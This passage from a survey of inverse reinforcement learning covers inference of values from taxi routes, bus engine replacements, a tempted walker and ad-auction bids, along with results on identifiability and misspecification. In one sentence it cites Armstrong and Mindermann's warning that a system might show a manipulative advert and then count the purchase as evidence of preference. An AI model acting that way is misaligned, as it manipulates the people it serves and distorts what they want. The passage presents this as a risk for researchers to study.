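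An older alternative applies the logistic rule at each junction, using the value of the best route after each turn as the score. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this makes a route's probability depend on where the roads fork. In their example, three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn. The junction model gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives all three the same probability. But the maximum-entropy model gives too much weight to routes that are nearly identical. If two routes differ only in which side of a small square they go round, it counts them as two full options and doubles their combined weight.

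### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The researchers split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted 22 features to a fifth of the remaining trips and kept the other 7,403 for testing. The models then predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

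| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logistic rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model is related to the strict model. Fitting it means finding costs that make the drivers' routes clearly better than every alternative, which is difficult when drivers are inconsistent. It did worse than both models that allow for noise, although even the fastest route matched most of the distance drivers travelled.

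The fitted weights also assigned a penalty in seconds to turns and types of road, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for every segment, which discourages routes made of many short streets. These penalties describe 25 drivers collectively and may not match those of any single driver. The researchers could also apply Bayes' theorem to the model to estimate a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used similar taxi data to predict the next turn as well.

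### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same approach to a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million training routes. To their knowledge, it was then the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real setting. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route exactly. Predicting that drivers would take the fastest route was correct for 38.9% of car trips worldwide. Adding penalties that engineers had tuned by hand, such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads, raised this to 42.8%, and the learned rewards raised it to 49.6%. In a smaller set of cities, they also tested predictions for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where the learned rewards improved on the hand-tuned penalties by about 24%.

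Barnes and colleagues also compared several choice models for car trips in nine metropolitan areas. They tested each model with a simple reward and with a flexible one. The simple reward was a weighted sum of road features, and the flexible reward added a neural network and a separate adjustment for every road segment.

| Assumption about drivers | Correct with simple reward | Correct with flexible reward |
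|---|---|---|
| Take the best route (maximum margin) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Logistic rule at each junction | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Hybrid | 45.5% | 50.3% |

In the hybrid, drivers consider all routes for the next ten steps and assume the single best route after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, which would explain the hybrid's slightly higher accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, since the three models that allow for noise are within half a percentage point of each other, whereas the flexible reward adds nearly 5 points to each. Accuracy at predicting routes is therefore little help in identifying which model correctly describes how drivers choose.

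The trips came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so some of them were presumably following its directions. Rewards fitted to their routes would then partly reflect the app's earlier advice.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

An economist had reached nearly the same model two decades before the taxi study. Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and every month he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. A new engine was expensive, but old ones cost more to maintain and might break down. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of these decisions to infer what Zurcher thought the costs were. He called this the "inverse" of the usual problem, in which an engineer knows the costs and works out when to replace the engine.

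On average Zurcher replaced an engine after about 216,000 miles, but the mileage ranged from about 80,000 to nearly 390,000. If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal planner would replace every engine at the same point. Rust considered adding random errors to the optimal decision, but thought it inconsistent to assume that someone optimises and then departs from the optimum at random. He instead assumed that Zurcher saw things that the records did not show, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a workshop with no free bays. These are the private shocks described earlier. With Gumbel shocks, the probability of each action is

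$$P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \quad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \quad V(s) = \ln \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

In this model, $V$ is higher than the value of the best action, because someone who will learn more before deciding benefits from having several good options.

The taxi model is a special case with no discounting and only one possible result for each action. Multiplying the probabilities of the turns along a route then cancels all the intermediate values and leaves $e^{\text{total reward}}$ divided by $e^{V(\text{start})}$, which is the maximum-entropy formula with $Z = e^{V(\text{start})}$.

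Rust fitted the model to 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses. For each guess at the costs, a computer solved Zurcher's planning problem and calculated how probable his actual decisions were, then tried a better guess. Choices alone give costs only in arbitrary units, so Rust converted them to dollars using the average cost of replacing an engine on the newer buses, $9,499. He estimated that Zurcher expected monthly maintenance costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on these buses and by $1.70 on an older group. The difference explains why Zurcher replaced engines earlier on the newer buses even though replacing them cost more.

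Assuming near-optimal behaviour is more reasonable here than in most cases. Zurcher had over 20 years of experience, and his job gave him good reason to get the decisions right. Rust also showed him several curves for how the chance of replacement might rise with mileage. Zurcher picked those that level off at 7 or 8% a month, which supported Rust's preferred versions of the model.

### The discount factor

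Rust's estimate assumes that Zurcher gave next month's costs almost the same weight as this month's, with $\gamma = 0.9999$. A myopic Zurcher, with $\gamma = 0$, would replace an engine only when that month's maintenance, including any private shocks, cost more than a new engine. Maintenance costs would then have to rise much faster with mileage to explain the same decisions. Rust's myopic estimate, converted to dollars in the same way, is a rise of about $126 for every 5,000 miles, over 30 times the forward-looking estimate.

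When Rust assumed that costs rise linearly with mileage, the forward-looking version fitted better, with p-values against myopia of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older group. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the mileage data for the older group and got 0.078, which is weaker evidence than Rust's phrase "clearly reject" suggests. The paper's replication data cover all six of Rust's main tests, and the p-values are essentially the same as his, according to the data's summary.

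The assumption about the shape of the cost curve matters more than these differences. When Rust allowed costs to vary with mileage in any way at all, the two discount factors fitted exactly equally well. This would happen with any amount of data. Rearranging the equations above gives

$$r(s,a) = \ln P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Given the observed choice probabilities, an analyst can pick any discount factor and any function $V$ and use this formula to calculate a reward that reproduces them exactly. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this kind of relationship to describe every reward that leads to a given policy.

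The discount factor therefore has to come from knowledge about the person or about the form of the reward. Rust argued that Zurcher's must have been high, because myopia would imply implausible cost increases. That is a good argument about bus engines, where we know roughly what repairs cost, but it would be much harder to make about someone choosing between leisure and study, because nobody else can check how much they value each.

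### Potential-based shaping

Even when the analyst knows the discount factor, the formula does not determine $V$. Adding any function $D$ to $V$ changes the reward by $D(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D(s')]$ without changing any choice probability. This is the potential-based shaping introduced at the start, with $\Phi = -D$. Ng, Harada and Russell studied it in 1999 as a way to give a learning system helpful extra rewards without changing which behaviour is optimal.

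Shaping is harmless to optimal behaviour because the additions cancel. Along a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$ they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose a driver who does not discount future rewards receives 5 extra points on entering the city centre and loses 5 on leaving it. Every route from one suburb to another gains nothing overall, however often it crosses the boundary, and every route from a suburb to an office in the centre gains exactly 5. The bonus doesn't change the ranking of routes between any two places, so even a complete record of the driver's trips could not show whether it is real. The bonus would make a difference if an app had to suggest an outing with no fixed destination, because the app would send the driver to the centre to collect the 5 points.

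If people choose by the logistic rule, and the analyst knows the discount factor, the size of the noise and how actions lead to new states, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward for each state and action is shaping. If people always choose optimally, the reward is much more ambiguous, because choices without noise do not show how strong a preference is.

Cao and colleagues show how to remove more of the ambiguity when choices follow the logistic rule. An analyst can determine the reward by observing choices made for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. For example, the analyst might watch a driver before and after a city rebuilds its roads, but the driver's values must stay the same. Using discount factors is hard because the same person would need to have two known ones.

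### Good predictions from wrong values

A model can predict people's behaviour well using rewards that they do not have. In Nottingham, Google's map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, while the standard model routed them on a long, narrow detour. The flexible reward in Barnes and colleagues' study corrected this by adding a large bonus to the gated segment. The bonus works for predicting routes, but as a description of what drivers value, it would mean that they enjoy going through the gate. If someone later corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the app could start sending people out of their way to use the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful filtering of the data, some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users want.

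Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward is acceptable for imitating someone but not for learning what they want. Imitation is enough for a system that will face the same roads, prices and choices as the person it copies.

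For the older buses, Rust's myopic and forward-looking models of Zurcher predicted the same number of replacements at the actual price of engine parts, $4,343. At lower prices the myopic model predicted more replacements than the forward-looking one, and at higher prices it predicted fewer. Prices had hardly changed in ten years, so past decisions provided almost no direct test of these predictions.

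Researchers can check inferred values directly only when they already know the true ones. econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026), part of the documentation for a software package, simulates a superintendent with known costs and fits several methods to the simulated decisions. It scores each method separately on how closely it recovers the costs and how closely it reproduces the decisions.

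## A walker who gives in to temptation: separating values from mistakes

The route models above allow drivers to make random errors, which average out over many trips, but mistakes that people repeat in the same direction don't average out. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a sign of what this person wants could predict future smoking very well and still get the person's values wrong.

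The main example is a walker, Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. She can choose between a vegetarian café and two identical branches of a doughnut shop, one slightly closer than the other. Alice takes the shortest path towards the café, but goes into the farther doughnut shop when she passes it on the way.

This is a poor plan whatever she wanted. She should have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted to reach the café. An analyst can explain her behaviour in several ways that imply different values.

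| Assumption about Alice | Explanation | Inferred values |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, apart from noise | She slipped, or she likes this branch better than the other | Unclear, or a taste for this branch |
| Ignorant | She didn't know that the nearer branch was open | She prefers doughnuts |
| Biased towards the present | She set out for the café and gave in at the door | She prefers the café, but not overwhelmingly |

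### A planner with a present bias

Evans and colleagues model the bias as hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ sets the strength of the bias. Unlike a constant discount factor, this can reverse a preference as time passes. Someone may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but take the 100 dollars when day 30 arrives. The walker's choices follow the logistic rule:

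$$P(a \mid s, d) \propto e^{\beta\, EU(s,a,d)}, \qquad EU(s,a,d) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU(s',a',d+1)\big].$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $s$, $d$ is how far ahead that action lies, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. When the walker actually makes a choice, $d$ is 0.

The model also needs an assumption about how she predicts her own next action. A naive walker draws $a'$ from $P(\cdot \mid s', d+1)$, so she expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. A sophisticated walker draws it from $P(\cdot \mid s', 0)$, which is how she will choose when she gets there.

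Each place to eat has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a minute later, a total of 2. Lunch at the café is worth 4 and then 6, a total of 10. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 minutes away in one direction. The café is 6 minutes away in the other, and the second doughnut shop is on the way to it, 4 minutes from the start. A longer route to the café takes 8 minutes and passes neither shop. With $k = 1$, the discounted values are:

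| Option | From the start | At the second shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 0.90 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| Café, direct route | 1.32 | 2.83 |
| Café, long route | 1.04 | – |

Without noise, a naive walker sets off directly for the café, because 1.32 is the highest value in the first column. But the doughnut is worth more than twice as much as the café when she reaches the shop's door, so she goes into the shop. A sophisticated walker with the same utilities foresees that the direct route would lead her to a doughnut worth 0.67, so she takes the long route. Evans and colleagues call the sophisticated walker Beth.

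The method doesn't require the analyst to decide in advance which kind of walker she is. It treats her utilities, her beliefs, the noise in her choices, and the kind and strength of her bias as unknown, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each combination is, given the walk. If Alice knows the area, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and prefers the café. If a noodle shop on Beth's route has closed, her detour may also be explained by her heading there without knowing it had closed.

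### Comparing the model with people

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

In another experiment, participants received no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The model's three most likely explanations for each walk matched the participants'. For both the model and the participants, false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. The model ranked temptation lower because temptation explains these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

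A third experiment showed 50 people three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of participants chose that answer. A model without present bias would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. This close match is weak evidence for the model, because 54% of 50 people is 27, which is hardly different from an even split. People may also share wrong intuitions, and Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human judgement.

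### Splitting behaviour into values and planning

The walker model works because it allows for only a few kinds of mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what happens when the analyst assumes nothing about mistakes. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including all the person's skills and biases. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. The analyst knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner and a reward function such that $p(R) = \pi$.

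Any reward can satisfy this equation, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ anyway. Here are four pairs that fit Alice perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces Alice's behaviour | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
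| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
| Her real planner, after reversing the sign of the reward | The negative of her real reward | She dislikes the café and plans, imperfectly, to get what she dislikes |

Preferring simpler pairs does not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three rows add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The pair in the last row differs from the true one by two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

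Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the first three, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Their evidence is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order in which questions are asked. The proof about simplicity assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone who already knew the true pair could design a language that expresses it in a single character.

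More data would not help, since the analyst already knows what the person would do in every state. The problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity about optimal drivers, which an analyst can reduce by watching them in different environments. It also affects any system that acts on the inferred values. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever such a system does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the system's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

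Knowing how a person reached a decision might help separate her values from her mistakes. A poker player who calls a bet may want to win and believe she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and believe, because he seems confident, that he has the better cards. If she were a computer program, an analyst who knew what the variables stood for could read the code to find out which calculation she had made.

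### The economists' version

Economists have a similar problem when they use choices to measure well-being. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin note that the traditional method assumes "100 percent rationality". In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they write that people do things they would not do if they could fully assess the consequences, and that such mistakes may be common in areas economists study.

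*Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) goes further, arguing that no amount of data on people's choices could show which situations are better for them, even if everyone chose perfectly rationally. For instance, Alice's choices on a street with a doughnut shop show how she ranks the places to eat there, but not whether she would be happier on a street without a doughnut shop. Correcting for her present bias would not solve this problem, because it is separate from the problem of mistakes.

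The usual reply to the problem of mistakes is that modest assumptions make inference possible again. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that an analyst who makes minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward can infer the rest from enough data. In Alice's case, we can reasonably assume that she would behave differently if she wanted something else, which rules out the planner that ignores the reward. If her reward depends on where she eats and not on each step she takes, we can also rule out the two planners that look only at immediate reward. We can rule out the reversed pair if we assume that, across most situations, she does better than chance at getting what she wants.

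Further observation can separate the serious explanations that remain. If Alice is an ignorant walker who wants a doughnut, she will go to the nearer branch next time once someone shows her a map. If she is a naive walker, she will set out for the café again despite the map, and give in again.

The reply seems right, but none of these assumptions comes from watching Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share many of them, since we routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree.

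The assumptions matter even more when a system can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system may show someone a manipulative advert and then take the resulting purchase as evidence that the person likes the product. Without some assumption about manipulation, the system has no basis for treating that purchase differently from any other.

### How wrong a model can be

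Even modest assumptions may be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the analyst may draw the wrong conclusion. Their analyst has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were correct. This inferred reward passes their weaker test if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter test if it also ranks all other policies in the same order.

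| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates: same optimal policies | Errors it tolerates: same ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is correct |
| Logistic rule | Any pattern of noise in which the best actions are the most frequent | A wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong amount of noise, and others that are hard to describe | A wrong amount of noise |

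The last model extends the maximum-entropy model of drivers to environments that involve chance. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about how actions lead to new states (the dynamics).

The theorem for the logistic rule shows that an analyst who assumes this rule can still find the best policy for people whose errors follow a quite different curve, as long as those people try every action sometimes and choose the best ones most often. Alice does not meet this condition, because at the shop's door she is most likely to take the wrong action. The theorem gives the exact limits on how far people's errors can depart from the logistic model, so it offers no guarantee for someone with a bias this strong.

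An example shows why the discount factor matters. A woman can walk straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a park on the way. Her real reward is A in the table, and her discount factor is 0.95. The last two columns show the total value of stopping at the park.

| Reward | On reaching the park | On leaving for home | Total if $\gamma = 0.90$ | Total if $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
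| B | 91 | −100 | 1 | −4 |

Under the logistic rule, the walker stops at the park 73% of the time. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.90, reward functions A and B fit this behaviour equally well, because they differ only by potential-based shaping. If the analyst chooses B, a system that plans for her with the correct discount factor will avoid the park. If the analyst had used the correct factor to infer her preferences, they would have rejected B, because with that factor B implies that she would stop at the park only 2% of the time.

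In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but a year later they proved that it may not. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.949 instead of 0.90, rewards of 4,746 and −5,000 have the same effect as B. They total 1 at 0.949 and −4 at 0.95.

An error in the dynamics has a similar effect. Suppose the analyst thinks an action's two possible results are equally likely. Rewards of 1 and 1 average 1, but so do rewards of 101 and −99. If the real probabilities are 48% and 52%, the second pair averages −3.

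### Measuring the error in a reward

We need a way to measure the distance between two rewards before we can say that an inferred reward is badly wrong. Subtracting one from the other is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 can produce a large difference without changing the best choices, while a tiny reward differs little from its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore compare rewards using a STARC metric. For each reward, they take the smallest of all the versions that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average. They scale this version to length 1, then halve the distance between the two scaled rewards. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order,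 and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are roughly unrelated, with a distance of about 0.5. In the park example, the distance between A and B is 0 when the discount factor is 0.90 and 1 when it is 0.95.

A small distance under this metric also guarantees that the worst-case loss from acting on the wrong reward is small compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, a large loss is possible.

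Using this measure, Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. They also show that a tiny error in the observed choice probabilities can produce a distance close to 1. For example, someone who prefers the café to a doughnut by 0.01 chooses the café 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75%, so an analyst could easily confuse the two.

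That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because STARC rescales every reward. Reversing a faint preference therefore scores as a complete failure, even though the person would hardly notice the difference. The results about discounting and dynamics are more worrying because they also apply to strong preferences.

These are worst cases. Under Reward B, the woman greatly enjoys arriving at the park and hates leaving it even more. If the analyst rules out rewards with a magnitude above 10, the value of stopping at the park must lie between 0.5 and 1.5 at the correct discount factor, so the preference can't reverse. A weaker preference could still reverse within that limit. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but point out that the true reward must remain among them. An analyst should check whether the conclusions hold across several plausible discount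 factors.

### Mistakes as evidence

Mistakes can also tell an analyst who understands them more about a person's values. If Alice never gave in to temptation, she would go to the café whenever it was worth more in total than a doughnut, so her walk would show only that its value was above 2. The naive Alice would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop if the café were worth less than about 6.8 in total, with the same split between arrival and afterwards, and would have walked past the second shop if it were worth more than about 21. Her mistake therefore narrows the café's value to between about 6.8 and 21, provided that the analyst knows the strength of her bias and the value of a doughnut.

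In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea on simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise. Some planned only a few steps ahead, for instance, and others overestimated their control over chance events or expected good outcomes too often. Each acted in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards, and the researchers calculated exactly how much their behaviour revealed. With enough data, every kind of bias or noise except a distorted sense of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

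In a simulation of a car joining traffic, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four possible rewards. Their behaviour therefore gave almost no information about the reward, scoring 0.004 on a scale where 1.39 would identify it completely. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour was more informative, scoring 0.70.

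These gains depend on modelling the mistakes correctly. When Chan and colleagues assumed that biased people were rational apart from noise, the inferred rewards could be worse than the guess they started with. An approximately correct model often avoided this. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually worked better than one that assumed only noise, as did a model that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

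Skalse and Abate allow any reward and look for the worst case, while Chan and colleagues averaged over a short list of moderate rewards that left out extreme ones like B, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. The short list is probably closer to the rewards of someone choosing lunch. But we can still learn little from Chan and colleagues' experiments about real people, who have several biases at once, none of which an analyst knows exactly.

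### Learning biases and values together

If a person's biases are unknown, an analyst might try to learn them from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by training a neural network to imitate biased planning. Chan and colleagues report that the benefit was very limited. Shah's team attributed this to the network being less reliable than exact planning.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does not assume that people are trying to maximise anything. It trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind each one, so that the model can learn any regular link between them, including regular mistakes. The method came close to the highest possible score on a benchmark from Shah and colleagues' study and did well on simulated robot tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it. These pairs are easy to obtain in simulations, where researchers choose the reward, but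 with real people they would have to find out what each person wanted. Chan and colleagues avoided human data because a mistaken assumption about people's biases would also distort the supposedly true rewards.

Other recent methods keep the logistic rule but let $\beta$ vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who may neglect some features when they demonstrate a task. The robot points out the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations. The model assumes that the person's values are the same in both sets of demonstrations, but gives each set its own rationality level for each feature. This is a modest assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for. The researchers set the levels using simulated human feedback, so the method doesn't yet learn them from people.

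*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who judge the answers of language models. Earlier methods varied $\beta$ with the type of feedback or the judge's expertise. This paper varies it for each response, because giving less weight to every judgement made in a situation that invites bias would also discount the judgements of people who avoided it.

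According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, earlier research on learning from imperfect people, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's policy stays fixed. This assumption is doubtful even for Alice, who might learn to take the long way round after a few disappointing doughnuts.

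## Bidders in ad auctions: behaviour read as low-regret learning

When someone searches for running shoes, the search engine auctions the advertising positions next to the results. An advertiser may enter thousands of these auctions in a week and change her bid many times. The company running the search engine records every bid but doesn't know how much a click is worth to her, which it needs to know to predict how she would respond to a new auction rule. The models used for drivers and for Alice assume a fixed way of choosing, so they don't suit an advertiser who is still learning how to bid.

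### Two auction rules

Search engines commonly use the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, which gives the most visible position to the highest bidder, the next position to the second highest, and so on. Each advertiser pays only when someone clicks her ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept her position. In the simplest version, that is the bid of the advertiser just below her. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction fills the positions in the same order, but charges each advertiser the value that the others lose because she takes part, as measured by their bids.

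Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80. Ana values a click at €10, and her two rivals bid €6 and €2.

| Ana's bid | Clicks | GSP payment | GSP profit | VCG payment | VCG profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 100 | €600 | €400 | €280 | €720 |
| €5 | 80 | €160 | €640 | €160 | €640 |

The VCG payment of €280 is the sum of what the other bidders would gain without Ana. The €6 bidder would move up and gain 20 clicks, worth €120, and the €2 bidder would gain 80 clicks, worth €160. In a VCG auction, no bid earns an advertiser more than bidding her true value, whatever her rivals do. In the GSP auction, Ana earns more by bidding €5, so an analyst who took her bid as her value would underestimate that value by half.

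### Replacing equilibrium with low regret

Economists who infer advertisers' values from GSP bids have usually assumed a Nash equilibrium, in which each advertiser's bid is the best response to everyone else's. They then look for the value that would make the observed bid optimal. This extends the assumption of optimal behaviour from a single driver to many advertisers, who must all behave optimally at once.

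Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, give several reasons to doubt that advertisers reach an equilibrium. Advertisers would need correct beliefs about their rivals, in a market where new campaigns start every day and the search engine keeps running experiments. There may also be several equilibria, leaving the analyst to guess which one the advertisers reached. Even finding one can be too hard. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, under standard assumptions about computation, and concludes that people can't either.

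Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that advertisers have low hindsight regret. Let $U_t(b; v)$ be the profit in period $t$ from bidding $b$ when a click is worth $v$ and the rivals bid as they actually did. An advertiser who bid $b_1, \dots, b_T$ has the regret

$$\text{Regret}(v) = \max_b \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_t(b; v) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_t(b_t; v).$$

A bidder's regret here is the average amount she would have gained by making the best single bid throughout. Unlike anticipated regret, it is not a feeling, and she doesn't have to know how large it is.

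Advertisers in equilibrium have no regret of this kind, but many simple learning methods also achieve low regret. One of them, exponential weights, chooses each bid with a probability that grows exponentially with what that bid would have earned so far. This is the logistic choice rule with past earnings as the score. For 60 possible bids and 1,500 auctions, the formula Hartline gives limits expected regret to at most about 10% of the largest possible payoff, even if rivals do their best to mislead the bidder. The guarantee requires the bidder to see, after each auction, what every possible bid would have earned.

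### Values and regrets that fit the bids

An analyst who assumes low regret still doesn't know how low it is. Nekipelov and colleagues therefore treat the regret $\epsilon$ as a second unknown and look for every pair $(v, \epsilon)$ that fits the bids. They call these pairs the rationalizable set. If always bidding $b$ would have changed the average number of clicks by $\Delta P(b)$ and the average cost by $\Delta C(b)$, a pair belongs to the set when

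$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every bid } b.$$

Suppose an advertiser keeps changing her bid, and the analyst compares her results with two fixed bids.

| Bids | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour | Profit if a click is worth €3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual bids | 10 | €20 | €10 |
| Always low | 6 | €6 | €12 |
| Always high | 12 | €24 | €12 |

Bidding low would have saved €14 and lost four clicks, so the bidder avoids regret only if a click is worth at least €3.50. Bidding high would have brought two more clicks for €4, so she avoids regret only if a click is worth at most €2. No value satisfies both conditions. The smallest regret consistent with her bidding is €2 an hour, which occurs when a click is worth €3. If the analyst allows a regret of up to €5 an hour, any value from €2.25 to €4.50 is consistent with her bidding.

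The conditions are linear inequalities, like Afriat's for shoppers. The smallest regret measures how far the bids are from fitting any value, and the value at which regret is lowest serves as a single estimate.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of Bing's GSP auctions. They chose nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. Each account had many listings, which are advertisements with their own bids. To compare listings, the researchers measured regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. About 30% of the listings had almost no regret at the best-fitting value. The regrets of the rest were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 40%, which the researchers took as a sign that the software was still learning. They estimated that advertisers typically bid about 60% of what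 a click was worth to them.

The 60% figure is plausible, since bidders in a GSP auction have reason to bid below their value, but nobody could check it because Microsoft's data do not include the true values. High regret could also have other causes, such as a change in the value of a click during the week.

### A game with a known answer

Researchers can check the estimates in experiments where they set the payoffs themselves. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) uses data from an experiment by Selten and Chmura in which people played simple games 200 times. In one game, the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. The table shows the first player's payoffs and, in brackets, how often each outcome occurred in one session. Nisan and Noti hid the payoff $x$ and tried to recover it.

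| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | $x$ (7%) | 0 (4%) |
| Down | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

In equilibrium the first player uses both actions, so both must give the same average payoff. If the second player chooses Left with probability $p$, then $px = 9p + 10(1-p)$, so $x = 10/p - 1$. The second player chose Left 68% of the time, so the equilibrium estimate of $x$ is $10/0.68 - 1$, or about 13.7.

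For the minimum-regret estimate, the analyst calculates what the first player would have earned from each fixed action:

- Always choosing Up would have earned $0.68x$ per round.
- Always choosing Down would have earned $0.68 \times 9 + 0.32 \times 10 = 9.32$.
- The actual choices earned $0.07x + 0.61 \times 9 + 0.28 \times 10 = 0.07x + 8.29$.

The regret is the larger of the first two amounts minus the third.

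| $x$ | Always Up | Always Down | Actual | Regret | Weight $e^{-3 \times \text{regret}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.40 | 9.32 | 8.64 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
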